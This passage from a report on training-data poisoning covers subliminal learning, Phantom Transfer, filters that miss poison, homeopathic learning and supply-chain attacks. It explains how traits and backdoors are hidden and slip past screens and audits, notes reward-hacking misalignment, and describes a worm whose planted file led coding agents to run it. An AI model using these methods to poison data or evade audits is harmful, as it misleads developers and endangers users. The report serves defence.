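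The teachers might have made the insults slightly kinder. A further check found seven dolphin paraphrases that softened or reversed the criticism, about 0.3% of those examined. That seems too few to explain the result, but no person checked the whole set. The test also covered only one model, and paraphrasing a sentence may test a preference less strongly than arguing for or against it would.

### Is the trait a single direction inside the model?

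The theorem shows that a student can move towards its teacher, but it doesn't show what the student learns. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a student language model mostly learns one *steering vector*, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations.

A system prompt about cats shifts the teacher's activations in a certain direction while it writes numbers. The team measured this shift and found that training produced a similar one in the student. When they removed the direction from the teacher but left the cat prompt in place, its numbers transmitted almost nothing. Adding the direction to a model without a cat prompt made its numbers transmit the preference.

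The theory also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn from numbers the same ones that the team could induce by adding the vector directly. The vector had no effect for four animals, and students didn't learn those either. According to the theory, most transfers between model families fail because each model represents cats differently and the same direction has a different effect on its number lists.

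The researchers acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete. Removing the direction from a trained Qwen2.5-7B student eliminated more than half of the learned preference, but not all of it.

### Does the trait travel through accidental connections?

A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If meaningful links like this carried the trait, a careful auditor might spot them. Hadley and Gultepe think the links are mostly accidents of how the model stores information, and that the student can pick up the trait through them because it has the same accidental links.

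To test this, the researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should blur meaningful links, which would weaken the transfer, but it should also create more accidental links. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. The increase held across ten repetitions with different noise. This is good evidence that accidental links can carry a trait, but the researchers don't claim that only accidental links do.

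Unlike Blank and colleagues, Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitated a steering vector only if the researchers had used one to bias the teacher. Students whose teachers were biased with a system prompt didn't imitate one, even though they learned the preference at least as well. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the system prompt caused while the teacher wrote numbers, whereas Hadley and Gultepe derived their vector from requests to talk about each animal. But the choice of vector doesn't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to learn a steering vector directly from the prompted teachers' numbers.

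Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that related traits leave similar patterns in the data. If the links between traits and data were completely random, data from a teacher that loves lions would have no particular reason to resemble data from one that loves tigers. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of choosing green more than that of choosing emerald. In 678 of 900 comparisons (75.3%), some other answer gained more, relative to its starting probability, than the teacher's own trait.

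These findings are compatible if a model represents emerald and green by similar directions, and the effect of each direction on the numbers is accidental. Similar colours would then change the numbers in similar ways, but the changes would mean nothing to a reader. This explanation would also fit Blank and colleagues' theory. Zhao and Zhong found that adding the teacher's prompt direction to the student's activations was one of the better predictors of which traits would increase.

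### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that this transfer is a side effect of training with small adapters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using adapters of different ranks. The original model chose wolves 8.9% of the time. The trained model chose them 1% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning transferred none of the animal preferences. They propose that an adapter with limited capacity matches the numbers by learning the teacher's preference, while a model with more freedom can learn the numbers without the preference.

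The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default system prompt gives the model's name, and the student had seen that prompt in every training example. When the team tested the rank-32 student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the rate dropped from 50.4% to 19.9%. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. A trait this fragile could disappear when a developer writes a new system prompt, but developers could also miss it in tests that use a different prompt from the finished product.

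The stronger claim, that subliminal learning requires LoRA, hasn't held up. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transferred a preference with full fine-tuning in the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia. Blank and colleagues had also found plain gradient descent ineffective, and thought the effect needed an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the size of each weight's steps separately. Tang and colleagues got plain gradient descent to work by raising the learning rate.

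Tuning also affects transfer in Qwen. The preference transfers at every LoRA rank and with full fine-tuning, given a suitable learning rate for each rank and enough different examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands. Small adapters need far less data, so LoRA makes the effect easier to produce but isn't its cause. The results from tuning the learning rate don't refute the separate finding that transfer depends on the prompt.

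### Must the two models be the same?

Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They compared small models that differed in the random weights that pretraining starts from, in the order of the training text, or in both. The published models that were supposed to differ only in their initial weights turned out not to, so the team trained its own. (The theorem's shared starting point is usually a later one, the finished model from which researchers make both teacher and student.)

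The table shows the share of students that chose the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical gain among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
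| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these shares are well above chance, so the models don't have to match. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared starting point is sufficient but not that it is necessary. But among these pairs, the typical gain fell from 35.3 points for the same model to 6.0 when only the data order differed, and to 2.5 or less when the initial weights differed. Some of the largest gains between different Pythia models also came after the students had trained for so long that they had become worse at ordinary text.

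To find out what carries the preference, the team counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists. They then filled new lists with numbers drawn at random at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers found that shuffling numbers between lists removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma.

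The signal therefore seems to take different forms in different models. In Pythia, much of it lies in how often each number appears, which an auditor could count and compare with lists from a clean copy of the model. In the others, most of it depends on which number follows which, or on which list is paired with which prompt.

Students picked up the preference more readily from a teacher that was a different model when they trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings, including some between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. A simpler cause may be that a teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even when the text contains no animals, and the student can copy that directly. In a related test that left animal names out of the calculation, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, though some transfer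 remained between copies of the same model.

### What an attacker would need

An attacker who expects developers to fine-tune a popular open model could download it, give it a harmful trait, have it write thousands of correct maths solutions and publish them as a free training set. The attacker would not need access to anyone's machines or control over anyone's teacher model. Reading the solutions and checking the answers would reveal nothing wrong.

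For the attack to work, a developer has to fine-tune the same model and use enough of the attacker's data. In the experiments with numbers and paraphrases, the biased teacher wrote every training example. That is very different from planting 250 documents in a huge dataset, and it leaves open how much of the trait would survive if the attacker's examples were only 5% of the total. The bicycle firm would be a poor target as long as it trains its small open model on traces from a stronger model of a different family. (Phantom Transfer, an attack that grew out of work such as *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, does pass between families, but through ordinary-looking prose.)

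The attacker would also have trouble controlling which trait the model picks up. Gisler and colleagues' method worked well for dolphins but barely for wolves, and Zhao and Zhong's results suggest that an attempt to promote one company might help its competitor more. An attacker who wants an agent to send customer records to a certain address would do better with ordinary poisoned traces, since 100 were enough in Boisvert and colleagues' shop experiment. Subliminal learning is better suited to a broad change, such as making a model generally less safe. It may not be limited to broad changes, though, because *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that earlier work has also passed on backdoors this way.

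An attacker may not even need to write any data. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, explain how to hide a trait by choosing from existing examples. Many datasets pair a preferred answer with a rejected one. For each pair, the attacker measures how strongly a model favours the preferred answer, first with a system prompt about owls and then without it:

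score = (log-probability gap with the prompt) − (log-probability gap without it)

The gap is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. A positive score means that training on the pair pushes the model slightly towards behaving as if it had the owl prompt. These small effects add up over thousands of high-scoring pairs, even after the attacker removes every pair that mentions owls. Every example in the selected set would be genuine, so comparing the set with the original source would show only that some examples were missing. Syla and Li add that the data probably strengthens tendencies the model already has rather than teaching it anything new.

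### Transfer without an attacker

A company that trains its next model on the output of an earlier one could meet most of the conditions for subliminal learning by accident. Both models may come from the same base, the earlier model may write most of the training data, and the chat format is usually the same. If the earlier model has a fault that nobody has noticed, the new model could inherit it without any attacker being involved. Accidental transfer may be a more likely problem than a deliberate attack, because an attacker would have to arrange all of these conditions from outside the company.

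A company might also know about the fault and wrongly think that filtering the data had removed it. *Reward hacking* is when a model earns a high score by cheating, for instance by tampering with the tests its code has to pass. Askin and colleagues cite research on realistic training pipelines in which developers removed every episode of reward hacking from the data, and the next model still became misaligned.

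Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated each dataset and testing that model for unwanted traits. This is fairly easy for a company that uses its own model as the teacher, since it can test the model directly, with the same prompts it will use in the finished product. Someone who downloads a free set of maths solutions may not know which model generated them, or how that model responds on other subjects.

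## Screening training data before use

A developer who can't test the model that generated a dataset can still examine the data. A *screen* scores each training example, and the developer deletes or reads the ones that score badly. Each kind of screen measures a particular feature of the text, so it misses poisoned examples that leave that feature unchanged.

### What each screen can see

The simplest screen searches for keywords, such as a politician's name or a command that deletes files, but it finds only what the developer thought to list. A frequency check doesn't need a list, because it compares how often each word appears in the training data with how often it appears in a reference dataset. It would detect an unusual trigger phrase repeated in 250 examples, but probably not a trigger made of everyday words.

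Perplexity screens flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. They catch random strings and clumsy insertions, but Liang and colleagues' detector missed most messages that had linking sentences around them. An attacker can also have a language model write the poison, which may then be more predictable than the clean data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned training sets of the kind developers use to raise benchmark scores. On all three tasks, the poisoned examples had lower median perplexity than the clean ones, and a screen for high perplexity that flagged less than 5% of clean examples caught at most 2.8% of the poison. A screen for unusually low perplexity would have worked well on two of the tasks, but the developer would have had to know to check for that.

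Sometimes poisoned and clean examples overlap too much for a screening threshold to separate them. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on models' written reasoning where a threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones.

A *model judge* is a language model that reads each example and decides whether it looks harmful. It can catch dangerous advice that contains no suspicious words, but it can't catch an example that is harmless when read alone. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a model judge and three anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean maths examples. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary questions and answers. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, guard models did little better on most of the poisoned agent traces.

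Other screens turn each example into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and look for a group that differs from the rest. Some instead use the model's internal activity, or the change each example would make to the weights. All of them depend on the poisoned examples having something in common and being numerous enough to form a group. *GradSentry* (2026) compares several such methods, by default on data that is 10% poisoned, which is far more than many attacks need.

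Instead of trying to detect bad examples, paraphrasing has another model rewrite every example. This breaks up triggers that depend on exact wording. According to earlier work that Hadley and Gultepe cite, it also destroys the hidden signal in subliminal learning. The rewriting model has to be clean, though, since biased teachers can pass on a trait through their paraphrases. Paraphrasing is less useful for agent traces, because rewriting the sentences around a harmful tool call, such as one that sends a customer's address to a stranger, leaves the call in place.

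Most of these screens work better with a trusted dataset for comparison. A frequency check that uses general web text as its reference will flag differences in subject and style. It flags far fewer irrelevant differences if the reference is clean data for the same task from the same source, but a developer who has plenty of clean data for the task has little need for the suspect batch.

### Why a decent screen can leave too much poison

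Suppose 0.5% of a dataset is poisoned, and a screen catches 70% of the poison while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean examples. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, the numbers would be:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 500 | 99,500 | 0.5% |
| Flagged | 350 | 4,975 | 6.6% |
| Left after deleting flagged examples | 150 | 94,525 | 0.16% |

About 14 of every 15 flagged examples are clean, so someone who reads a few dozen of them may see nothing wrong and conclude that the screen is faulty. Deleting everything it flags removes only 5% of the clean data but leaves 150 poisoned examples. That is more than the 50 to 90 that planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, or the 100 that planted one in a customer-service agent.

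The same screen would protect a small dataset better. It removes the same share of the poisoned examples in both cases, but many backdoors depend on how many are left. If the bicycle firm's 5,000 traces included 25 poisoned ones, the screen would leave seven or eight, too few to plant any of the fine-tuning backdoors described so far that relied on poisoned data alone.

The measured performance of filters varies widely around these figures. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares filters on 19 poisoned collections of captioned pictures. One existing filter, VDC, caught 46.9% of the poison on average and wrongly flagged 23% of the clean pairs. In the example above, it would leave in about 265 poisoned items and discard nearly 23,000 clean ones. The paper's own filter, also called TraceGuard, caught at least 90% of the poison in every collection but wrongly flagged up to 16.2% of the clean pairs.

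A second screen would help if it missed different examples. Two independent screens that each caught 70% would leave only 45 of the 500 poisoned examples. But an attacker who writes natural, harmless-looking text can get past both a perplexity screen and a model judge, so multiplying their miss rates overstates how much they catch together.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested screening methods on poisoned data that contained almost nothing for the methods to detect. A teacher model answered 52,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. The system prompt told the teacher to love a particular target and express that love throughout its answers, while the request itself asked for short answers. The teachers were Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin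 and the United Kingdom.

Two filters then removed visible traces of the target. The first deleted any example that matched any of roughly 100 or more patterns, which for the United Kingdom included "London", "Newton" and even "lovely". For the second, GPT-5.1-mini was given a description of the attack and rated each remaining example three times for favourable sentiment. The team discarded any example that scored above zero even once. The surviving examples look like training data for a model that gives short answers. For instance, when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, the teacher replied "59°".

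The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the research institute AI2. After training, the team asked each student roughly 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion" and counted how often it named the target. Students almost never did if their teacher had no system prompt to love the target, but students of biased teachers often did in nearly every combination, even when teacher and student came from different companies. The main exception was GPT-4.1 as a teacher of love for Stalin, possibly because it resisted the role.

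In a further test, three more students each trained on 20,000 examples from Gemma-3-12B:

| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

An attacker could not have predicted these numbers. Qwen was the easiest model to turn towards Reagan and the hardest to turn towards Catholicism. Results were similarly uneven in tests with 30 public figures as targets, although the attack had an effect for more of the figures in larger versions of Gemma 3.

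The attack also needs a large share of poisoned data. Unless Draganov and colleagues state otherwise, every example in their training sets came from the biased teacher. When they mixed in clean data, the result depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for triggered backdoors, where the number mattered and the share didn't. Draganov and colleagues' results are weak evidence about the risk to a developer whose data is only 1% poisoned.

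The choice of prompts also mattered, because the teacher model has more room to express a preference when a request is more open-ended. Five thousand poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, made Gemma-3 name Catholicism more than half the time. The same number of answers to moderately open-ended requests made it do so less than 20% of the time.

Poisoned answers to narrow questions still appeared to help when added to the open-ended ones, since the student model was poisoned more effectively than when clean answers were added. A comment on *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggests a simpler explanation, that the clean answers pushed the student back towards normal and the narrow poisoned ones just didn't have that effect.

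Nobody knows which features of the text carry the preference. The preference passes between model families, so its transfer can't depend on shared starting weights the way subliminal learning seems to. Draganov and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, most models learn similar associations between a subject and a certain wording or tone.

### Eleven defences against it

The team tried 11 defences on the data. Five were *oracle* or control versions of ordinary methods or rewrote the data wholesale, so it helps to set them out by how they work:

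- **Random removal** deleted 10% of the examples, as a control.
- **Word frequency** used ordinary Alpaca answers as its reference in the basic version, and a clean copy of the same dataset in the oracle version.
- **Model judge** looked for suspicious themes in the basic version. In the oracle version, it knew the target, the method and the teacher.
- **Paraphrasing** had GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer.
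- **Embedding methods** looked for unusual groups or outliers in four different ways.
- **An oracle classifier** learned from real poisoned examples for all four targets.

The team first checked that the screens worked on other attacks. Both basic screens caught every example with an odd trigger word in an existing backdoor dataset. An oracle judge, which has information that a real defender would lack, caught all 1,035 examples of an attack that hides answers to multiple-choice questions in the names of flowers. It flagged none of the 1,035 clean examples.

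No version of the frequency check or the judge flagged more than 5.8% of the examples poisoned by Phantom Transfer. The basic judge flagged 0.1% to 1.2% of the poisoned examples, but 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on Gemma-3's data with each defence applied.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
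| Random removal | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Model judge, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Model judge, oracle | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation Clustering (embeddings) | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral Signatures (embeddings) | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
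| SPECTRE (embeddings) | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation Forest (embeddings) | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Oracle classifier | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% and roughly halved it for Catholicism, but didn't help with the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates them. With about 50 questions per figure, chance could explain differences of ten points or so, but not drops this large. The classifier stopped the attack when the target was Stalin. Neither defence was reliable across targets, and the classifier needed examples of the poison it was meant to detect.

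The team did not formally test whether people reading the data would notice anything. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning on short answers, a style that may suit some products but not a coding agent.

### Auditing the finished model

Since the data looked clean, Draganov and colleagues audited the student models. They used Petri, a program in which one model questions a suspect model and another judges the conversation. They also asked the students directly about their favourite things and loyalties and, where possible, had them complete sentences such as "My loyalty is to".

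Petri could not reliably distinguish student models with a preference for Reagan from an unpoisoned Gemma-3. On a ten-point scale of how much attention a model needed, the poisoned students scored between 6.2 and 7.8 with the standard instructions, and the unpoisoned model scored 6.4. Direct questions worked better. A GPT-5 judge found something wrong in every test of the poisoned students, compared with 30% of tests of the unpoisoned model. However, it seldom identified the problem, mentioning Reagan in 40% of the tests of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma-3 and none of those of the other students.

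The team then made the preference conditional. They told Gemma-3 to love Reagan when rewriting the prompts and to love Catholicism when answering them. Student models trained on 25,000 of these examples and 25,000 clean ones named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. Direct questioning now raised an alarm in 20% of tests for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 80% for Gemma-3 and 0% for OLMo-2. The rate for the unpoisoned Gemma-3 was 10%. The judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. Only the two Gemma-3 models can be fairly compared, because the team did not audit unpoisoned versions of the others.

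Methods that use a model's internal response to the data look more promising. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda identified the planted trait in Phantom Transfer's data without being told what to look for. But their test material included both poisoned and clean datasets, and a buyer seldom has a clean version of the data it is buying. For subliminal learning, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that finds and blocks a hidden trait without harming task performance. Hadley and Gultepe also found a trace of the teacher's bias in the weight changes that the data would cause, but they showed this only for teachers biased with a steering vector.

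### When clean data activates the poison

In the bird-name experiments, clean names strengthened a backdoor. This contradicts the assumption, shared by every screen that judges examples one by one, that an example is either harmful or harmless. Clarke and colleagues call the effect *homeopathic learning*, and in November 2026 they showed that it extends to hidden traits and to misalignment.

In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A new student trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a message mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the original lists had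 no such effect, and even 20 times as many poisoned lists led to German answers at most 4% of the time.

The misalignment experiment used examples of reward hacking (cheating to earn a high score). Each example had a system prompt that gave passing the grading script as the only goal. Developers use such *inoculation prompts* to tie bad behaviour to an explicit request, hoping that the model will behave well without one. The clean examples were the untrained model's answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary system prompt.

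When trained on 970 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the 970 examples (about 194) were poisoned and the number of training steps was the same, the rate was 15.7%. The model trained on this mixture had a rate of only 4.5% under the ordinary prompt, so a test without the inoculation prompt would have missed this increase. These are the highest rates reached during training, averaged over three runs, so they may overstate what a developer would see at the end.

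The rate depended heavily on how closely the clean data resembled the poison. It was 9.7% when Alpaca replaced the clean answers, 8.8% with general coding instructions, and 6% with school maths problems, which was no higher than with poison alone.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. Their model has two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (such as the name Michael). Like the shape and the patch in the digit experiment, the two always appear together in the poisoned data. The task affects much more of the text than a single name does, so the model can fit the data with a smaller coefficient on the task than it would need on the trigger. The penalty therefore favours attributing the poisoned output to the task.

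Clean examples contain the same task without the trait. To fit both these and the poisoned examples, the model has to lower the coefficient on the task and raise the one on the trigger. An ordinary conversation that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the trait appears there only after clean examples are added to the training data.

Let P be the number of poisoned examples, N the number of clean ones, and s their similarity to the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The share of the teacher's trait that appears when a conversation contains the trigger is

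L = 1 / (1 + r/P + r/(t + sN))

The constants t and r measure how strongly the penalty discourages attribution to the task and the trigger, respectively, and r is much larger. Clarke and colleagues use t = 50 and r = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (s = 1) raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated data (s = 0) leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise L above 6.25%.

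The formula reproduces the shape of the results, including the need for a minimum amount of poison. It doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4B learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, or why the effect disappeared in the German experiment when the team used a plain optimiser instead of AdamW.

The experiments are also limited. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) stress in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that they used small models and built their own datasets. Apart from the digit classifier, the models had four or eight billion parameters, and nearly all the training used adapters. Nobody has shown the effect in pretraining, in a large model, or in data that a company collected for real use.

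### Why separate audits can miss it

Suppose the bicycle firm buys sample conversations from two suppliers. A teacher model with a hidden trait wrote the first supplier's conversations, which all open with the same greeting. The second supplier's conversations are clean and don't use that greeting. The firm trains a test model on each set, finds nothing wrong with either, and combines the two sets to train the final model. That model could then show the trait whenever a customer uses the greeting.

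To catch this, the firm would have to test a model trained on the full mixture, using prompts that resemble each source. Removing either supplier's data could make the trait disappear, so a firm that tried removing one supplier's data at a time might blame the clean supplier.

Training data can give a model a fault that appears only in response to a trigger, even when no attacker is involved. Developers sometimes train one student model on the output of several specialised models. Clarke and colleagues point out that if one of these were a medical model with an unnoticed fault, the medical subject could act as the trigger, and the other models' output could act as the contrast by lacking the fault. The student would then show the fault only on medical questions.

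One suggested defence is to remove marks that identify the source, such as distinctive templates, before combining data. In the German experiment, deleting the users' names from all the data eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested. Nobody has tested this defence on realistic data, and some identifying marks can't be removed, such as the subject of a set of medical conversations.

The effect also complicates official advice. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. This should weaken Phantom Transfer, which depends on the share of poison. It should also weaken ordinary subliminal learning, since Clarke and colleagues cite work in which 25%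 of data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped the transfer. But dilution made no difference to Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, and it could strengthen a backdoor like the one in the German experiment. The guidance suggests making the extra data from small variations on existing examples, which is the closely matching kind that had the strongest effect. Developers therefore can't tell whether dilution will help unless they know what kind of poison is present.

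### Checking where data came from

Alongside measures such as encryption and access controls, the NSA guidance recommends tracking provenance. It advises recording a cryptographic hash of the data (a fingerprint like the checksums described earlier), signing every later revision, and keeping a log that people can add to but not alter. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop and look for changes.

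Storing a training file's hash where a compromised package can't change it would expose any edits the package makes to the file. Hashes also help detect *split-view poisoning*. Some large datasets list the web addresses of pictures instead of containing the pictures, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace what is there. According to the guidance, this can cost as little as $60 for one dataset. If the list includes a hash of each original picture, the downloader can reject the replacements.

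An attacker can get around hash checks by editing Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, because the hash is computed from the edited text and will match. The guidance suggests taking snapshots in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for people to review them. Hash checks also miss corrupted traces from a tampered tool and bad answers from a poisoned teacher model, because the developer records the hash after the data is corrupted.

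A *lineage record* shows how each example was made. For the bicycle firm, it would list the teacher's exact version, the prompt, the packages in use, the version of the order-lookup tool and the date. The record helps the firm act on a warning, though it doesn't detect attacks itself. If the tool's vendor reports that an intruder controlled its server for a week in March, the firm can find every trace from that week and every model trained on them. After the LiteLLM compromise, a developer with such records could have identified the synthetic data that passed through the bad versions.

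Developers can also use lineage to identify which generator to test, as Gisler and colleagues recommend. Under the NSA guidance, model suppliers should certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. This certification depends on the supplier's own checks, so a supplier can honestly sign it for a model with an undiscovered backdoor.

Using a generator from a different model family than the student greatly reduces subliminal learning but doesn't stop Phantom Transfer. Having two unrelated generators answer the same prompts could also expose a message that only one of them inserts, though it wouldn't expose a tampered tool that misleads both. If the developer trains on both sets of answers, any mark that distinguishes them could provide the contrast that homeopathic learning needs, so it is safer to use the second generator only for comparison.

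The most direct way to test a batch is a *held-back comparison run*, in which the developer trains one model with the batch and another without it, then compares them. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that fine-tuning alone can shift a model's answers, so the second model should train on a similar amount of trusted data for the same task. Repeating both runs several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

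A comparison run could reveal a new preference for one company, a rise in insecure code or a general loss of safety, even if every example looks harmless. It will miss a backdoor unless the tests include the trigger. It also requires at least one extra training run per batch, which is feasible for the bicycle firm if the model is small but would be impractical for each source in a pretraining dataset.

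An attacker who can test examples against a developer's filters can keep revising them until they pass. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* therefore suggests limiting who inside an AI company knows how its filters work. It also suggests that if research shows data generated partway through training is especially risky, the company should accept such data only after tracking and vetting its origin.

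## Vetting packages, plugins and suppliers

Developers use screens and comparison runs to look for damage in data they already have. Checking packages, plugins and their suppliers can prevent some of that damage, and also covers attacks that don't alter the training data, such as password theft. Each check tests something narrow, such as whether a file has changed since its publisher signed it. Several attacks in 2026 worked because malicious components passed these checks.

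### Inventories

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the packages in a piece of software, their versions and the packages they depend on. An *AI bill of materials* adds models, adapters and datasets. When someone announces that a version of LiteLLM steals passwords, a developer with an up-to-date inventory can find in minutes which machines have it, including those where it was installed as a dependency of another package.

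The Coalition for Secure AI wants developers to keep a similar record of their training data, including a tamper-proof note of the proportion drawn from each source. An attacker who tripled the weight of a web forum containing poisoned posts would make the model see those posts three times as often, without changing any file in the dataset.

Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre recommend AI bills of materials as a defence against backdoored models. These inventories list a model's components but don't show whether the components are safe, and a supplier can't list a backdoor it doesn't know about.

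Hosted plugins are also hard to track in an inventory. The bicycle firm can record the name of its order-lookup tool and the date it was connected, but the vendor can change the code on its server without issuing a new version.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) suggests going beyond a list by using *reproducible builds*. The supplier releases a model's parts with build instructions, and the buyer assembles them and compares the result's checksum with the published one. This works well for ordinary software, but the buyer of a large model would have to repeat the training, which few can afford. Small differences in hardware can also change the resulting weights, so the checksums might not match.

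### Signatures and build provenance

A digital signature shows that someone with the publisher's private key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. *Build provenance* adds a signed statement from the build system that names the package's source code and build process. Many projects follow SLSA, a set of standards for such statements. A provenance check could have exposed the March versions of LiteLLM, which attackers uploaded without using the official build system.

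Checking provenance would not have exposed packages that the Miasma worm released in June 2026. Miasma, a malicious program that spreads itself, stole developers' credentials and used them to tamper with more software. The details here come from *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS. On 1 June, attackers took over the credentials that Red Hat's automated build system used for publishing. They released malicious versions of 32 packages, which carried valid SLSA provenance because the credentials were genuine.

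Two days later the worm infected another 57 packages, this time running its code from a build file that most security tools didn't inspect. It then stopped using packages and added files directly to projects on GitHub. The files configured Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code to run the worm when a developer opened the project or started a session. The Cursor file was a written instruction to the agent, which ran the worm because the instruction looked like routine set-up.

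On 5 June GitHub's automated systems disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. NSFOCUS describes the malicious change in only one of them, so the worm may have altered fewer than 73. The shutdown broke other companies' builds that relied on some of these repositories. Keeping local copies of essential components protects against this.

The worm got into that repository through an account that attackers had already used to tamper with a Microsoft package on 19 May. Either Microsoft did not replace the account's token for 17 days, or the worm stole the replacement too. NSFOCUS blames TeamPCP, the group behind the March compromise of LiteLLM, but the underlying toolkit had been public since May, which makes attribution harder.

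NSFOCUS recommends changing credentials and checking projects for unexpected configuration files. Opening unfamiliar projects with automatic tasks turned off is also sensible. The Miasma worm left a decoy token on infected machines and erased the user's files if anyone cancelled it, so an incident team would have to remove the worm before cancelling the token.

Provenance is still worth checking, because an attacker then has to take over the build system instead of just stealing a password. But valid provenance shows where a package was built, and the buyer still has to decide whether to trust the people and machines that built it.

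### Version pinning and Plugin4Shell

*Pinning* a component means specifying its exact version, so that an installer can't download a newer one. LiteLLM's build system downloaded the tampered copy of Trivy in March because nobody had pinned Trivy's version. Some repositories let a publisher replace the file behind a version number, so a strong pin also includes the file's hash. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends such pins for all code used in training.

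Plugins for coding agents often come from Git repositories, which store versions of a project as *commits*. Each commit has a 40-character identifier calculated from its contents. A marketplace can review one commit and list its identifier, and the agent is supposed to install exactly that code.

AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes how four leading agents asked Git for a plugin's pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could give other code a name that Git would confuse with the pinned commit. The agent would install that code and still report that it had installed the pinned commit. AIR calls this a "zero-click" attack because the agent could install the replacement automatically.

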